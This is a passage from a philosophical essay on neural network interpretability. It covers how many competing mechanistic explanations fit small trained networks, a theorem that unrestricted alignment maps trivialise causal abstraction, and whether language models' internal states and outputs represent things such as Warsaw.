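Some matches fail the test. If we match "both" with t instead of q, the same swap also reduces p to 0, and the light stays off. In ordinary use, t and q always have the same value, so no probe could distinguish them, but they have different effects.

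The network's first layer fits one algorithm and its second layer fits the other, so a full description of the network mentions both. The network determinately uses both algorithms, just as the shop's device has both a lamp and a heater.

### Counting the explanations

Trained networks are harder to interpret. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of an explanation ever rule out all but one. They trained very small networks on logical functions and searched for every explanation that passed the tests.

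Researchers usually explain how a network computes something in one of two ways. Some begin with a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers after they remove everything else, and work out what each neuron in it does. Others begin with an algorithm and look for neurons that affect the output as its variables would when activations are swapped between inputs. Méloux and colleagues tried both on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which had learned exclusive-or perfectly. To interpret a circuit, they chose a cut-off for each neuron, counted activations on one side as 1 and on the other as 0, and looked for a logic gate that fitted. They didn't count reversing the 1s and 0s as a new interpretation.

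| What was not unique | What they found in this network |
| --- | --- |
| The circuit | 85 circuits that each gave every answer correctly |
| The interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 sets of logic gates per circuit, on average |
| The algorithm | Both of the two algorithms they tried passed every swap |
| The place where an algorithm runs | 159 perfect matches between the two algorithms and groups of neurons |

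As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several functions at once lowered the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

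The totals overstate how much there is to disagree about. A circuit with one idle neuron added counts as a second circuit. If two quite different circuits can each do the job alone, then it is a definite fact that the network has a backup.

In another network of the same size, one circuit has 24 interpretations. The first two that Méloux and colleagues list agree about all four inner neurons and differ only in the gate they assign to the output. Those two gates give the same answer unless both neurons feeding the output are 0, which never happens in ordinary use. An experimenter could set both neurons to 0 and see what the network does, so this looks like underdetermination. The search allowed both interpretations because it left out David Chalmers's requirement that the right transitions also occur in circumstances that don't arise.

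Other entries are harder to resolve. One neuron in the circuit is a NAND gate (0 only if both inputs are 1) if the cut-off is just below zero, and a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0) if the cut-off is 0.321. Its activations must therefore fall into three bands, like the voltages in Oron Shagrir's three-level device, and the middle band can be grouped with either of the others. Shagrir invented his device to make a point, but this neuron came from ordinary training.

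The 159 matches in the first network had also passed every swap, so intervening doesn't always reduce the explanations to one.

It is unclear whether any of this carries over to large models. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers, but those layers were only three neurons wide.

### A theorem about unrestricted mappings

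In the staircase network, each variable had its own unit, but trained networks tend to spread information over many units. Researchers therefore usually re-describe a layer before they look for variables in it. A re-description, or alignment map, is a reversible way of turning the layer's activations into a new list of numbers. To make a swap, researchers convert the activations, change one or more of the new numbers, and convert back.

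Rotating a layer to find a match can be quite harmless. Geiger and colleagues report a network that had learned to classify two pairs of objects by whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. No group of the network's units matched this algorithm, but rotating one layer was enough to reveal a match.

If any re-description is allowed, however, the test becomes worthless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that every algorithm for a task then describes every network that solves it, given five assumptions:

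1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

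In outline, the proof starts from the fact that a layer keeps all inputs distinct, so its activations are in effect a complete record of the input. A re-description can therefore put the value of the algorithm's variable in one place and keep the rest of the record in the spare units. After a swap, the variable's value comes from the source and the rest of the record comes from the base. The network would not normally produce this mixture, so the re-description can translate it back into any activations. The proof has it translate the mixture into activations that lead to the output the algorithm would have given, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

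Whoever wrote the re-description had to know the algorithm's output in every case and wrote those outputs into it, so the network contributed hardly anything.

Putnam made a similar claim about automata with inputs, and Chalmers showed that a device which records all its inputs nearly confirms it. Chalmers later required each part of the computation to have its own physical region, which would block the theorem. But this requirement would also rule out the network that needed only a rotation, which the algorithm seems to describe well.

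The theorem guarantees that a suitable re-description exists, but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. In one of their tasks, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango, followed by "Kristi gave it to", and the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has a single inner variable, which records the order of the two names. With a flexible enough re-description, the algorithm matched the language models' outputs after 100% of swaps, even when the models were untrained, with random weights.

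An untrained model can't do the task, so it doesn't meet the fifth assumption and the theorem doesn't cover it. This makes the result more striking, because an algorithm for choosing the right name passed a test as a description of models that don't choose it.

### Restricting the mappings

The obvious reply is to allow only simple re-descriptions, such as rotations. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues studied, simple maps gave much more sensible results. The match between model and algorithm was poor at first, improved as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. They admit that they can't formally explain why this should count in favour of simple maps. They also note that a simple map sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, which suggests that the map itself was performing part of the computation.

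If simplicity is only a matter of taste, the investigator is choosing the answer. A better reason to care about rotations is that the next layer can pick up the quantities they bring out in a single step, since each layer begins, roughly speaking, by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives. If a quantity takes an elaborate calculation to extract, the network may never extract it. What the later layers respond to is a fact about the network, but it isn't always what is simplest to describe. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences appear to store them in a way that no rotation reveals, and still use what they store.

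The swapping test can also find a variable that a model does not have. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a competent English language model with one extra neuron, which is −1 when the subject of a sentence is a man and +1 when it is a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose we rotate the layer's coordinates so that one of the new coordinates combines the idle neuron with that direction. If we take this coordinate's value from a sentence about a woman and put it into a sentence about a man, the change pushes the activations towards a plural verb, and the model can continue "The man next to the counter" with "are" instead of "is". By the swapping test, the model has a variable that makes verbs plural for women, though it plainly has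 no such variable. The paper reports that a standard search found features of this kind in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

This counts against the swapping test, but not against the idea that there is a right answer. We know the imagined variable is spurious because we know the neuron is idle. Removing the neuron would never change the model's output, regardless of what anyone is trying to explain.

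A second reply is to test the mapping on new inputs. The re-description in the theorem's proof is a list of answers, so there is no reason to expect it to work for an input that wasn't on the list. The learned re-descriptions had the same weakness. They worked for new sentences but did badly when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on entirely different names.

Whether a mapping keeps working on new inputs is a fact about the network and the mapping, but someone still has to say which new inputs matter. A mapping can fail on a French sentence without being wrong about English. For a trained network, the range of inputs it was trained on is a natural choice that doesn't depend on the investigator. Testing new inputs also can't help with exclusive-or, because the staircase network has only four possible inputs and both algorithms already work for all of them.

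In a third reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion but deny that it matters much. They hold that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some re-description maps onto it. In principle, such a mapping even gives an experimenter perfect control over the network. But most of these algorithms don't *explain* what the network does, because a good explanation should let us predict cases we haven't seen, and what counts as good depends on what we want to know.

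They illustrate this with two circuits for the task about pairs. The first checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the results. The second also checks the left pair, but it doesn't use the result and works out the final answer from all four objects in one step. If the left pair matches and the final answer is "yes", the right pair must match too, so the second circuit can be re-described as containing both checks. It therefore implements the first algorithm in the minimal sense.

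Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces, and knows up from down. If she uses the first algorithm, she should manage a new version with arrows, because she only has to replace the faces with arrows. If her brain is like the second circuit, we have less reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the first algorithm would explain her success only if her brain implemented it in a way that extends to new objects.

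Our interests seem to decide which question we ask, but they don't decide whether she will manage the arrows or whether the result of the first check is used later. So appealing to explanation may concede less to the investigator than it seems to. It doesn't settle the case in which two algorithms predict everything we care about equally well, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that science may sometimes have to live with this. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and give identical predictions. Preferring the simpler explanation wouldn't settle the matter either, since it would be odd to reject an algorithm because it needs one more neuron than its rival.

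### Models that resemble one another

Some researchers hoped to learn what networks represent by comparing them. If networks with different designs and different training data end up with the same internal structure, that structure probably isn't an artefact of one investigator's mapping. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further and proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks become more alike as they improve because they are all approaching a model of the same underlying reality.

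In the comparison Landau and Keren describe, researchers give two models the same inputs and record how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs. One model might have similar activations for a cat and a dog, and very different ones for a cat and a lorry. If the other model shows the same pattern, the two are aligned, even if one processes pictures and the other processes text. Huh and colleagues found that bigger and better models were more aligned.

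That finding now looks less secure. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues proved in 2026 that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches, which can raise measured alignment as models grow. Many of the reported effects disappeared after they corrected for this, though some agreement about local structure remained. Gröger and colleagues proposed replacing the Platonic view with an "Aristotelian" one, which holds that models come to share limited structures that are useful for their tasks.

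The question of content may not depend on who is right about the measurements. Landau and Keren argue that even perfect alignment would leave open what the models represent, because it doesn't solve the disjunction problem. A state that both models share might represent dogs, or it might represent anything that is either a dog or a badly lit horse. They think researchers could settle this only by finding out which states carry content and how the model uses them when it succeeds or fails at a task.

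Alignment between two models is some evidence of what they represent, though it can't settle the question, just as a second copy of a map can't establish what place the map shows. If a picture model and a text model share a pattern, one good explanation is that both learned from records of the same animals and vehicles. A causal theorist can use that common cause to connect the pattern with cats and lorries rather than with an unrelated domain that happens to have the same structure. But people took the photographs and wrote the text, so the habits of photographers and writers also shaped both models. Those habits are a nearer cause of the shared pattern than any cat, and the models' agreement gives no reason to think the pattern represents cats rather than the habits.

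## A text-trained language model that names the capital of Poland

When someone asks a large language model for the capital of Poland, it usually produces the word "Warsaw". The model is the same general kind of neural network as the one that learned Othello. The first stage of its training also works the same way, except that it predicts tokens (words or pieces of words) in books and web pages instead of moves in a game. A model trained only in this way has had no contact with Warsaw except through text, which may seem to show that its states can represent only text.

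People often confuse the question of whether any state inside the model represents the city of Warsaw with the question of whether the word on the screen means the city. The answers could differ. The name "Warsaw" on a photocopied atlas page refers to the city, although nothing inside the photocopier represents it, and a traveller can think about Warsaw without saying a word.

### An octopus on a telegraph cable

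In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared language models to an octopus. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, retells their story. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at noticing which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the cable and starts replying to one islander in the other's place. Its replies look sensible, but when the islander mentions coconuts, the octopus seems to have no way to connect the signal with coconuts.

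Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail if an islander asked it how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions like that. They therefore imagine an octopus that the islanders may never detect. The worry remains even then, and it resembles one that Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 about programs that manipulate symbols. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up any word but finds only more Chinese words. Similarly, a language model works with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and each calculation produces only more vectors. The vector grounding problem is how any of these vectors could be about something in the world without a person to interpret them.

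One answer is that the text has causes in the world: people wrote "Warsaw" because they, or others they had learned from, had dealings with Warsaw. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with enriched uranium. Most people have never been near any, but they can think about it because their use of the word goes back to people who have. A language model's use of "Warsaw" may likewise go back to people who had dealings with the city.

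Williams is less hopeful about a causal account. People write about cities that are far away, imaginary or long destroyed, so a city's name in a text is a poor sign that the writer is near the city. A causal account also faces the distance problem again, because sentences about Warsaw are much closer causes of the model's states than the city itself.

### Colours, dates and places

Researchers have found many patterns inside language models that match patterns in the world. In 2013 Mikolov and others took a model's vector for "king", subtracted the vector for "man" and added the vector for "woman". The result was close to the vector for "queen". In 2021 Abdou and others found that the more alike two colours are, the more alike the activations that their names, such as "violet" and "turquoise", tend to produce. The match was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions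 in models' activations along which events are ordered by date and places by location.

Williams argues that none of this is enough to show that the models represent colours, dates or places, because some correspondences are coincidences and others are side effects of a different correspondence. For example, people may write "red" near "orange" more often than near "green". If a model's activations match these writing habits, and the habits match the colours, the activations will match the colours too. The colours might then play no part in explaining how the model succeeds.

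He therefore adapts Nicholas Shea's account of exploited correspondences and asks for two things:

1. Causal sensitivity. The model's later processing must depend on the relations between its internal states.
2. Success relevance. How well the model does its task must depend on how closely those relations match relations in the world.

Suppose the shades of the neurons in someone's brain happen to match the heights of the houses in her street. Nothing in her brain responds to the shade of a neuron, so this correspondence fails the first condition. Now suppose the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between some asteroids. Even if the frog's brain uses the distances between the patterns, the asteroids have nothing to do with whether the frog gets fed, so this correspondence fails the second condition.

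### Turning "Poland" into "Warsaw"

An experiment that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick published in 2024 bears on the first condition. They gave language models a prompt that asked for the capital of France, supplied the answer "Paris", and then asked for the capital of Poland. Partway through the calculation, the activations would have led to the output "Poland". Certain layers then added a particular vector to the activations, after which they led to "Warsaw".

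The researchers extracted this vector and added it to the activations while the model was processing other prompts. Adding it could change the model's output from "China" to "Beijing", or from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". So the vector seems to do something like mapping a country to its capital, and isn't just a stored link between "Poland" and "Warsaw".

The intervention often failed to change the output, though in many of those cases it raised the right city in the model's ranking of possible next words. It had no effect in 37% of cases. It worked more reliably for some other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense. The vector is therefore at most part of how these models name capitals.

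Williams admits that he has to extend the result a little to meet his first condition. He supposes that the model works out the difference between its activations for "France" and "Paris" and applies it to "Poland". The processing would then depend on a relation between states and not only on each state separately. One vector works for many countries, which gives his supposition some support, because adding it could hardly lead to the right city each time unless countries and capitals stood in roughly the same relation inside the model.

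But the experiment doesn't show whether that relation concerns countries and cities or only their names. "Beijing" often follows "the capital of China is" in text, so a model that had learned only which words go together might use the same vector.

### When the capital moves to Kraków

The true answer is usually also the one people are most likely to write. Williams imagines a case in which the two differ. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads so slowly that most people still write "Warsaw". Nobody has retrained the model, so it also produces "Warsaw". Whether this is a mistake depends on the model's task.

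| Task | "Warsaw" before the move | "Warsaw" after the move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the capital of Poland | Success | Failure |
| Predict what people are likely to write next | Success | Success |

We can describe the model either way. Williams's second condition is met only if a correspondence explains the model's success, so we can't apply it until we know which description is right. If we just choose the description that interests us, we are assigning the content ourselves.

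Williams and *The Vector Grounding Problem* both look to training for an answer, much as functional theorists look to natural selection in the frog case. When a model learns by prediction, the next token in the text determines how its weights change. If a web page gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, training on that page will make "Sydney" more probable, even though the capital is Canberra. A model with no other training therefore has the task of predicting text, and "Warsaw" still counts as a success after the move.

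Many models also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reviewers choose between answers to the same prompt, often with instructions to favour those that are helpful, honest and harmless. A second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the model's weights. Williams argues that this process selects against false answers *because* they are false. The model can then acquire the task of giving true answers, and answering "Warsaw" after the move is a failure.

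Coelho Mollo and Millière reach the same conclusion by distinguishing a model's proximate function from its ultimate function. The proximate function is to predict the next token, and the ultimate function is whatever the model is supposed to achieve by doing so, which may include making true statements about the world. They think this provides the standard of correctness that causes alone didn't provide. The model doesn't have to meet this standard often to have representational content. A prey animal may often flee when there is no predator, because a false alarm is less harmful than being eaten, but its alarm state can still represent predators.

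Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that a prompt can also provide a standard. In one experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, a few colour names with the numerical codes that screens use to display them. The model then produced good codes for colours that weren't in the examples. Its weights didn't change, but Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence that this kind of adaptation is equivalent to learning. However, the user who wrote the prompt chose the task, and the model loses what it acquired as soon as the prompt is gone. The standard depends so directly on what the user wants that it looks more like the coin detector's than the frog's.

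### Whether the model uses the facts or the text

Knowing a model's overall task doesn't settle what its internal states represent. Suppose a model has learned only to predict text, and the text so far is an essay by a pupil who is bad at geography. The model might first compute the real capital and then shift its prediction towards a likely mistake, using facts about the world to predict text. Conversely, a model whose task is to give true answers might rely entirely on which words usually go together.

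Williams proposes an experiment to tell these possibilities apart. In text, "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with its capital, "Abuja". Researchers could alter a layer's activations to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and then alter them to match the common word pairs instead. If the first change improves the model's performance more, the model is probably relying on the correspondence with real capitals. Better performance should mean better text prediction for a model trained only on prediction, and more true answers for one trained for truth.

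Chen and others did part of this in 2023. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of a city from the activations of two language models. They then pushed the activations towards or away from the values the probe associated with the city's actual position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at completing sentences about which country a city is in. Pushing them towards those values helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could.

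This shows that the models use something that corresponds to geography. Williams points out that Chen's group judged the answers by whether they were true, although both models had learned only to predict text. That probably matters little for a question like this, because the true answer will usually also be the most probable one. His more serious criticism is that the experimenters didn't compare geography with a rival structure, such as how often city names appear together. Writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together, so pushing the activations away from a city's real position may also have pushed them away from this pattern in the text.

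### True answers or answers that reviewers like

The appeal to human feedback faces its own indeterminacy argument. In the Kraków case, a reviewer who hasn't heard the news will approve of "Warsaw". Feedback directly rewards answers that reviewers approve of, or even answers that the second network estimates they would approve of. We could therefore say that the model's task is to give answers that reviewers believe, rather than true answers. Nearly all the answers that shaped the model may fit both descriptions.

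A defender can reply that reviewers approved of "Warsaw" because they believed it was the capital, and that they believed this because it was, so the truth helped to cause the feedback. This is a reasonable reply, but the model remains in roughly the same position as the frog, whose history left open whether it represented food or small dark things. The model's weights changed because reviewers approved of certain answers, and the reviewers approved of them partly because they were true. There may be no further fact about whether approval or truth sets the standard for the model's answers.

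It is also unclear which answers feedback affects. Reviewers see only a sample of answers, and perhaps none of them saw one about Poland. The tendency to produce "Warsaw" could then come entirely from training to predict text. Feedback might still have strengthened a general tendency to produce true answers, including those about Poland. If it changed only the tone of the answers, it gives no reason to say that the model's state represents the Polish capital.

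Another objection is that the reviewers are assigning the content, which would make it derived. They have to understand the answers to judge them, but, as with the Othello network, nobody assigns a meaning to any activation. A teacher who marks a child's geography test also relies on her own understanding of the answers, and we don't conclude that the child's thoughts about Poland have only derived content.

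The philosopher's problem may start earlier. In March 2026 Yiling Wu argued in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that functional accounts, along with four other families of theory, don't explain how a system first comes to represent anything. We can set out the argument against functional accounts as follows:

1. Selection gives a state content only if other parts of the system already use that state in the right way.
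2. Using a state in the right way means using it as a guide to something, which is already a form of representation.
3. So selection can explain what a representing system represents, but not how it became one.

Wu argues that fluent output doesn't show that language models have representations, because a model may respond only to statistical patterns. Wu doesn't claim to prove that they have none. If a model responded to content, we would expect it to solve problems even when their content conflicts with the usual statistics. Wu cites studies from 2024 or earlier in which models did worse when a problem kept its logical structure but went against common associations. Later models may do better. In any case, people also find it harder to follow an argument whose conclusion sounds wrong.

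The second step is the weak point. Before feedback begins, some of the model's states already affect its outputs, and we can describe these effects without mentioning representation. Feedback then preserves the weights that lead to approved answers. According to a functional account, a state comes to represent something because it was preserved for effects of the right kind. One can doubt that this is enough, but the account doesn't assume that the state already represented anything. If Wu's objection succeeded, it would apply equally to the frog.

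### Which bat is stuck in the window

Suppose some of the model's internal states do represent Warsaw. The word on the screen might still be meaningless, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it is:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have intentions of the right kind.
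3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

They support the first premise by considering ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is a cricket bat, and everyone else can see this and assumes she is talking about it. Most people would say that what Sita said is false, even though it is true on the interpretation her listeners naturally adopt. It seems to be false because she meant the animal.

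Ambiguity is only the most obvious case. "Boot" can mean the storage space of a car in British English but not in Canadian English, so what a speaker says with it can depend on which variety she is speaking. More generally, the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker with one of them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think intentions and beliefs do this. The intentions can be implicit, so people don't have to deliberately choose a language whenever they speak. Sita, for example, has one concept for the animal and another for the piece of sports equipment. If a thought containing the first concept leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends to refer to the animal.

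They give several reasons for the second premise. The program that breaks text into tokens gives "bat" the same number whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors indicates that they stand for words. Training teaches a model only which tokens tend to follow which. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and then finds words for it, whereas a model chooses one token after another, with some randomness.

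In reinforcement learning of the kind Williams describes, a score for the answer changes the weights, and no text supplies a correct next token. This counts against their other claim, that feedback is just more training in prediction.

The argument about "bat" has a gap too. The word has the same vector whenever it enters the network, but later layers change that vector according to the surrounding text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes a model's vectors as depending on context for this reason. The activations for "bat" after a question about flying mammals will probably differ from those in a report on a cricket match, and they may lead to different words later. Researchers could test this by copying the activations from the cricket report into the text about mammals and checking whether the model starts to write about cricket.

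Such a result might be enough for an implicit intention by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standards, which require only that an internal representation of the animal explain why the speaker produces the word. The result wouldn't show whether the activations represent bats or patterns in texts about bats, which is the question Williams asks about internal states. The dispute about words therefore depends heavily on the dispute about what the model's internal states represent.

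### Names that go back to other people

Externalists deny that the model needs an intention of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen describe a woman called Lucy who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. She reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Kurt Gödel proved it, so her claim is false. It is still about Peano, even though she has never met him and her only belief about him is wrong, because she picked up the name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can refer to Peano in the same way, since its training text uses the name for him.

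Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that Lucy refers to Peano, but think this requires her to intend to use the name as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark no longer refers to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, because few speakers could describe it, and that nobody has shown models can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention to speak like everyone else wouldn't settle which sort of bat someone means.

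Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and try to do without intentions. In *Making AI Intelligible*, a woman called Lucie applies for a mortgage, and a neural network gives her a score of 550. She asks what makes this number a measure of her creditworthiness. The bank's explanation has to mention the network's training on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. With different training data, the same network might have estimated people's political views instead. Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can use a name to refer to the dominant cause of the information associated with that name in its training. On this view, "Warsaw" refers to Warsaw because the city caused most of the information given under that name in the training text.

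Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned under that name, the model will refer to the boxer even when it gives some other Muhammad his credit score. They add that effects don't generally represent their causes.

The first point shows that the proposal is incomplete. A bank's customer may not appear in the training text, so his name has to get its reference from the conversation. An externalist can add the prompt to the relevant causes, because the customer's details entered the model through it. The second point is right about causes in general, which is why Coelho Mollo and Millière add a function. But for names like "Warsaw" and "Peano", the case of Lucy suggests that a speaker needs very little of her own to refer. It is less clear why the model couldn't have that little than why it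 couldn't decide which bat to talk about.

### The meaning of "and"

On another view, a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. Piantadosi and Hill use this view to argue that models' outputs are meaningful. It works best for logical words, since "and" doesn't refer to anything. Someone who means *and* by a word will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and will infer each of A and B separately from "A and B". On this view, a model that followed these rules would also mean *and* by the word.

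Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical AND gate follows the same pattern, though its 1s and 0s can stand for bright and dim just as well as for true and false. So following the pattern makes a word mean "and" only if the items it joins are claims that can be true or false, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye have argued that a model's sentences are not such claims.

This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to get meaning from structure alone. But the pattern is still useful to someone who has another reason to think that a model's sentences mean something. If "Warsaw is in Poland" and "Paris is in France" already have content, the model's use of "and" may be enough to give their combination content too.

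A city's name needs more than a role, because Newman's objection to structure applies to words as much as to place cells.

### Why the answers seem to mean something

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to explain why people learn so much from strings that mean nothing. They say that readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. They call this "ersatz" meaning, which is a kind of derived content. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out the sentence about the bat, a passer-by would read it in the same way. Readers of a model's output choose the interpretation most likely to teach them something, so they take "bats" in an answer about flying mammals to mean the animals.

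People find it hard not to read fluent text as meaningful. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this to seeing faces in clouds, and note that people already credited ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot, with understanding and empathy. So the fact that a model's answers seem meaningful is weak evidence that they are.

But the ant is a poor comparison, since its trail would match English by coincidence, whereas the model produces English because it learned from English. Lederman and Mahowald instead compare the model to a photocopier. A copy of a book means what the book means, although the machine has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a photocopier preserves the meaning of a text and a language model doesn't. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different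 meanings. If its texts had the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and produce the same strings.

That seems right, and the permutation argument about "cat" and "cherries" shows how two such languages might even agree about which sentences are true. But it follows only that a model's internal make-up doesn't fix what its words mean. Externalists believe this about people too, as in the case of Alice and Twin Alice. The model's words would mean different things in the two worlds because its training text would come from different communities. A photocopier would also work exactly the same way in both, and nobody thinks this makes its copies meaningless.

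### Images and tools

Many of the models that people use in 2026 take photographs as well as text as input, search the web and run programs. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that images and actions are neither necessary nor sufficient for solving the vector grounding problem.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do for their whole lives. A network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. It has far richer data than a language model, but it is still predicting records that other beings made through their own interactions with the world. They make the same point about CLIP, a real system that learned to match photographs with captions. Its vectors for the word "dog" and for pictures of dogs are close together, which connects one kind of vector with another. In their view, nothing in that training gave CLIP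 the function of getting facts about dogs right.

This seems too strict. CLIP's training rewarded it for matching the word "dog" with pictures that people had captioned as dogs, and most of those pictures showed dogs. That history could give CLIP a function that involves the world, much as the frog's history could. But the training would have rewarded CLIP just as much for matching captions with dog-shaped patterns of colour. Adding images gives the model a shorter causal path to dogs but leaves a new version of the distance problem.

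Actions matter more if their results affect what the system learns. In SayCan (2022), a language model breaks down a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot carries out. The language model doesn't learn from whether the apple arrives, so attaching the robot changes little about what the model's states represent. By contrast, Hill and others trained a system in a simulated room to pick up objects with made-up names, such as "dax", and rewarded it only if it picked up the right one. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this system represents the objects in its simulated world.

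The same distinction applies to a model that uses tools. Suppose Poland has just moved its capital to Kraków and the model can search the web. It may find a government page and answer "Kraków", although its weights still favour "Warsaw". Its answer then depends on a recent fact about Poland, which no version of the octopus could have managed from old messages. But if the model repeats whatever the page says, it may be tracking only the page.

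Suppose developers train the model to book train tickets and reward it only when it produces a valid booking. Success no longer depends on whether a reviewer likes the answer. However, a booking to Warsaw for a meeting in Kraków may still be valid, so this reward does not train the model to get the capital right. For that, the reward would have to depend on the traveller reaching the right city. Even then, a program would have to check the result by reading some record of the journey, and a sceptic can say that the model's task is to produce the right record. As with the frog's retina, a defender can answer that records mattered only as a means of finding out where the traveller was. This answer is stronger if training used many different kinds of check rather than a single program, because no one record would then explain all of the model's successes.
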